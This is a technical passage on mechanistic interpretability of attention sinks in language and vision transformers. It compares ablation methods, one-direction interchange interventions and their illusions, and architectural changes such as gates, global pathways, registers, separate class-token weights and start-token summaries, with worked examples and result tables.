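When the head rests on the token ($v = 0$), deletion correctly shows no effect, but blocking makes the output ten times as large. When the token delivers the same value as the others ($v = 1$), blocking shows no effect even though the link supplied 90% of the output. This second case could arise if a model stores one fact in several places. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) likewise finds that rescaling the remaining weights can reduce or increase the error. It is therefore best to run both experiments. If blocking damages the output and deletion doesn't, the head is probably resting on the token.

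The two versions can also give different results for tokens that deliver a large update. In the first layer of the model that Fesser and colleagues trained to broadcast, removing the attention to the source and rescaling the rest raised the error to 0.589, compared with 4.37 for zeroing the source's value vector. In the second layer, the error was 2.27 with removal and rescaling and 3.07 with zeroing. An average of ordinary value vectors was evidently a fair substitute for the source's value vector in the first layer but a bad one in the second.

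Link cuts are especially useful for markers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies prompts in which each answer option has a marker, a name and a description. It separately blocks a marker's attention to its own option's name, to its description, to the other options and to the question. As controls, it blocks other kinds of links in the same layers. If blocking the marker's attention did harm only when the description was the target, the marker would probably be collecting content. If blocking all of the marker's attention to other tokens did no harm, but blocking their attention to the marker did, it would more likely be serving as a label or a boundary.

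Information can bypass a cut in one layer by travelling through another, so *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocks the final token's attention to suspected storage positions in the last two layers together. Cutting more layers at once blocks more routes but also disturbs more of the model. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cuts links in windows of five layers and warns that the effect depends on the prompt and the window. An effect in one window is therefore weak evidence until the researcher has tried others.

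### Attribution trained on ablations

Knockouts are too slow for attributing every answer a model gives. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use them only once, or rather a simpler relative of them. They delete random parts of the input for a set of training examples and record how the probability of the model's answer changes. Then they learn a coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head, so that the score of a source $s$,

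$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,s}$$

predicts those changes. Here $a_{h,s}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the source while the model writes its answer. For new examples, the method needs only the attention weights. It did about as well as methods that run many ablations for every example.

In the earlier ten-head example, giving the eight resting heads coefficients near zero would stop the separator from seeming more important than "superb". But each head gets the same coefficient everywhere, so the method can't fully correct for a head that rests on a comma in one sentence and reads from it in another.

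### The best constant

Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage than the best constant, the one they use in optimal ablation. If $L(a)$ is the model's average loss with the replacement $a$, then a replacement $A$ drawn at random has the expected loss

$$\mathbb{E}[L(A)] \ge \min_a L(a)$$

because an average can't be lower than the smallest value. Zeros, the mean and randomly shuffled states all fall under this rule.

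Finding the best constant takes some training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts the vector by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the validation loss stops improving. The result only approximates the best constant, so substituting it may still do some damage unrelated to lost information.

The method can't test whether a model needs a fixed start token. The token's state is already a constant, so the best constant does at least as well as the original, and the measured damage can't be positive. The search may even find a vector that improves the model on the task.

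### Changing a single direction

Replacing a comma's whole state changes everything it stores, so it can't separate sentiment from topic. A narrower intervention changes the state along one direction only. If $h$ is the normal state, $h'$ the state from another input and $u$ a vector of length 1, the new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + u\,\big(u \cdot (h' - h)\big)$$

In case A of the earlier hand-built model, the value vector was $(3, y)$. Exchanging only its second coordinate swaps the label but keeps the constant 3, which the later layer also needs.

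However, such a swap can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) demonstrates this with a network with three hidden units. The first and third units copy the input $x$, the second is always zero, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but never affects the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies.

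Take $x = 1$, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For the donor input $x = -1$, the state is (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1. Now exchange the states along the direction that gives equal weight to the first two units:

$$(1, 0, 1) \;\to\; (0, -1, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2 \times (-1) + 1 = -1$$

The output is exactly the donor's, even though only the third unit, not this direction, carries the input to the output. This happens because the difference in the disconnected unit pushed the dormant unit to a value that it never has in normal operation.

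Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first removes the disconnected part of the direction and repeats the swap. In the example, that leaves only the second unit, which is zero for both inputs, so the output stays at 1 and the illusion disappears. The second measures how much ordinary inputs vary along each part of the direction. In the example, all the variation is in the disconnected part.

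Comparing the swap with a replacement of the whole component also helps. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that swapping along one of the misleading directions Makelov and colleagues found in a language model lowered the logit difference by 46.7% on the task of naming who receives something. Replacing the whole feed-forward block's output raised it by 8%. But the direction they considered genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state, so this comparison can raise suspicion about a direction but can't show that it is misleading. Checking the size of the change can't rule out a misleading direction either, since the swap never changes the state by more than the difference between two natural states.

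Wu and others replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. That is reasonable if the goal is only to control the output, but it doesn't support the claim that a token normally stores a result along that direction. Steering has the same weakness, because adding a direction can also activate a path that is dormant in ordinary use.

### Gates and a global pathway

Rebuilding a model tests whether a function leaves a token once it has somewhere else to go. Fesser and colleagues tried this for resting and broadcast. They gave heads a gate, which multiplies each coordinate of the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so a head can stay inactive without a rest position. For broadcast, they added a global pathway, which computes one vector $g$ as a weighted average over all tokens and adds it back to each:

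$$g = \sum_j \pi_j\, W x_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + o_i + \gamma_i\, W' g$$

The weights $\pi_j$ sum to one, $o_i$ is the attention output, and $\gamma_i$ controls how much token $i$ receives. Because $g$ has no position in the sequence, no head can attend to it.

Offering this pathway wasn't enough. In a version of their synthetic broadcast task, the second layer still gave the source 0.699 of its attention after they had added the pathway. They therefore added a penalty on the share of the attention update that all tokens have in common:

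$$\text{shared part} = \frac{\|\bar o\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|o_i\|^2}$$

where $\bar o$ is the average update. For two tokens with updates (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0) and the shared part is 9/10. With the penalty, attention to the source fell to 0.008, and the task error rose somewhat, from 0.310 to 0.365.

Interventions confirmed that the function had moved. Removing the second layer's attention update no longer affected the error, while removing that layer's global pathway raised the error to 1.654. Inserting the global vector from another sequence brought the outputs much closer to that sequence's content.

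Fesser and colleagues then trained four versions of an image model from scratch with LeJEPA, a method that needs no labels. The table gives the number of sinks per image and the scores of linear probes on the finished models (higher is better).

| Model | Resting sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation, ADE20K | Segmentation, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 21.2 | 60.1 |
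| Gating | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Global pathway with penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Gating and global pathway with penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 21.7 | 61.0 |

Gating eliminated the resting sinks but produced about 40 times as many broadcast sinks. Adding the penalised pathway removed 86% of these. The model with the fewest sinks had the worst scores, so removing sinks isn't a sensible goal in itself.

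The increase in broadcast sinks is the more robust of the two gating results. Fesser and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if at least 90% of the tokens put half or more of their attention on the same token. Under a stricter rule that required this of every token, the baseline had only 0.02 resting sinks per image, so gating had almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still rose from 0.02 to 1.56. Even 3.80 is small for a count that covers 368 heads.

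The count classifies the new sinks as broadcasting based only on the length of their value vectors. But a gate acts after the attention step, so a head can attend to a token with a long value vector and still add nothing. Some of the 3.80 sinks may therefore give heads a new way to add nothing instead of broadcasting. Zeroing their value vectors would show which ones broadcast, but Fesser and colleagues ran those tests on pretrained models and the synthetic tasks, not on these four models.

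The probe scores don't show a clear winner either. Fesser and colleagues trained each of the four models once, and the two with the penalty also started with a different scale on each layer's output. In separate experiments with three runs per design, the baseline's VOC score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. The combined model's 0.9-point lead could easily be chance, unlike the 7-point loss with the penalised pathway alone.

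Registers can take on both resting and broadcast, but they don't separate the two functions. In DINOv2-G, adding four registers moved both functions from the patches and the class token to the registers, which absorbed nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks. Most of the register sinks had short value vectors, as expected for resting, and a smaller group had the signs of broadcast.

### Separate processing for class and patch tokens

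Another option is to keep the class token but process it with different weights from the patches. In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) found that trained models already separate the two to some extent. The normalisation before each attention step makes the class token much less similar to the patches. It can do this with shared weights because some dimensions have large values only in patches and others only in the class token.

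They trained DINOv2 models with separate weights for the two kinds of token, but the tokens still exchanged information through attention. The segmentation and depth scores are averages over three datasets each.

| Separate weights for | Extra parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 85.4% | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalisation in every layer | 0.05% | 85.1% | 65.6 | 1.178 |
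| Also queries, keys and values in the first third of the layers | 8% | 85.2% | 66.6 | 1.165 |
| Also all other weights in the first third | 33% | 85.3% | 66.1 | 1.174 |

Extra capacity alone is an unlikely explanation, because the largest of these models isn't the best and the change that adds the least capacity provides half of the segmentation gain. A model with separate queries, keys and values but shared normalisation did no better than the baseline.

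The experiment shows that shared weights had limited the patch features. It doesn't show which functions the class token has in the middle layers, since patches can still attend to it and it can still store global information. To find out, researchers would have to run the storage and resting tests on the new model as well.

Marouani and colleagues also tried CaiT, a design in which the class token joins only after the patches have passed through the main layers. This is close to what Lappe and Giese recommend, because the class token can't store anything in the middle layers. ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.3% to 84.0%. When the attention heads in both models were given learned key and value biases, which can absorb surplus attention, it fell only from 85.4% to 85.2%. Making the class token more faithful may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, though the patches still mix with each other.

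### Untrained registers and sink parameters

Researchers can also add a token to a trained model. When Jiang and colleagues added a single blank token to DINOv2-L, it removed all the high-norm artifacts from the attention map, and adding more tokens made almost no difference. They also found that one token could approximate the combined update from several trained registers, and they suggest that the registers' main function may be to hold large activations.

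This agrees with the finding that small DINO models need registers to be present but don't need the registers' specific content. However, Jiang and colleagues compared the updates by cosine similarity, which can hide image-specific differences between registers.

Some language models have a more direct replacement for a rest position, the learned softmax bias of OpenAI's open models, also called a sink parameter. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that this parameter and a resting first token both act like an explicit gate. If the sink has a value vector of zero, the head's output is

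$$o_i = (1 - a_{i,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \tilde a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where the weights $\tilde a_{ij}$ sum to one over the other tokens. A head that gives the sink 0.9 of its attention has a gate of 0.1.

They also report that zeroing the first token's value vector in standard language models barely reduces performance. This result is better evidence of resting than a short value vector alone, because it tests whether later layers depend on the token's contribution.

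A dedicated place for surplus attention doesn't always absorb all of it. Fu and colleagues note that in DeepSeek-V4, which has sink parameters, the first token can still receive substantial attention, though they give no figures. They treat this attention as surplus too, so on their reading the true gate is one minus the combined attention to the sink parameter and the first token.

A head might plausibly use both the learned parameter and the first token to control when it stays inactive, because the parameter is the same for every query, while the first token's score can vary with the query. But the first token can also send a constant vector, which the parameter can't. Since the parameter already lets a head stay inactive, attention that stays on the first token is a reason to check whether the token has another function. Measuring the token's value vectors in each head would be a start,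 and zeroing them would test this directly.

### Letting the first token see the prompt

The opposite experiment gives a rest position something to store. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) changed the attention mask at a single layer of trained language and vision-language models. At that layer, the start token could attend to the whole prompt instead of only to itself while the model processed the prompt. All other tokens kept their causal mask, and the weights didn't change.

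The start token's state then became specific to the prompt. Zhu and colleagues took 500 inputs and tried to match each start token's state with the average state of the other tokens from the same input. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time, but they correctly matched up to 68% of inputs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

Adding content to the token also reduced the attention it received in later layers. The average drop ranged from 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B to 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of that attention moved to image tokens in the Gemma models and to the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL.

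A plausible reason is that the start token's key attracts attention only while the token's state keeps its usual direction. Adding a summary changes that direction, and the softmax can turn a modest drop in score into a large drop in attention. If the start token has 0.9 of a head's attention and its score falls by 2, its share becomes

$$\frac{9e^{-2}}{9e^{-2} + 1} \approx 0.55$$

The other tokens' share rises from 0.10 to 0.45, so their contributions become 4.5 times as large. Changing one token's content therefore also changes how strongly the head reads from all the others.

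Zhu and colleagues report better answers, but the gains are hard to interpret. With the same step-by-step prompt, the mask change raised Llama's average score on four text benchmarks from 56.2 to 60.9. Part of this gain only offset harm from the prompt, since Llama did better on three of the four benchmarks when it answered directly. Using the better of the two prompts for each benchmark would have given an average of 59.7 with the original mask. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average on four image benchmarks rose from 77.3 to 78.6.

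Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the cause of the gains. Later tokens may read the summary from the start token, or they may benefit from paying more attention to the prompt. Llama had the smallest shift in attention but a larger gain than Qwen3-VL, which suggests that the shift isn't the whole explanation, although this compares different models on different benchmarks.

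Three further conditions would help:

| Condition | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Keep the new value vectors of the start token but restore the original attention weights | The effect of the summary |
| Keep the new attention weights but restore the original value vectors | The effect of the shift in attention |
| Give the start token the summary of another prompt | Whether the summary has to be about this prompt |

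The last condition is informative only because the new mask gives the token something to store.

### From the rebuilt model back to the original

A rebuilt model doesn't necessarily show how the original worked. Suppose a researcher adds gates that remove the need for resting, and finds that the remaining sinks broadcast. This would not establish that broadcasting was the main function of the original sinks.

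Someone who studied only the gated model of Fesser and colleagues would be wrong about both the function and the location of the sinks in the baseline model. In the gated model, 98% of the sinks counted as broadcast sinks, compared with 20% in the baseline, where 56% were resting sinks. The class token held 76% of the sinks in the baseline, 52% in the gated model and 13% in the model with both changes.

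A narrower inference is safer. If a new component can do only one thing, and a pattern disappears when the model gets that component, the pattern probably served the same purpose. A comparison model should have an equally large component that can't serve that purpose, such as a gate that takes the same value for every token. Otherwise, the pattern might have disappeared because of some other effect of adding the component. A pattern that remains may still serve the same purpose as the new component. In the synthetic task, the global pathway could carry the broadcast, but much of the broadcast stayed in attention without the penalty.

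Edits to a finished model, such as adding an untrained register or a new mask, keep its weights, so a researcher can compare each head before and after the change. However, the later layers then receive states that did not occur in training, as they do under zero ablation. Retraining from scratch avoids this problem, but the functions can then move to other parts of the model, and the heads can no longer be compared one by one.

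Claims about the original model therefore need to be tested on that model. Suppose that zeroing the start token's value vector in one head of Llama 3.1 8B has no effect in the original model but does damage after the mask change. The head attended to the token without using its value vector until the mask was changed, so the damage in the edited model is no evidence that the token stored information in the original.
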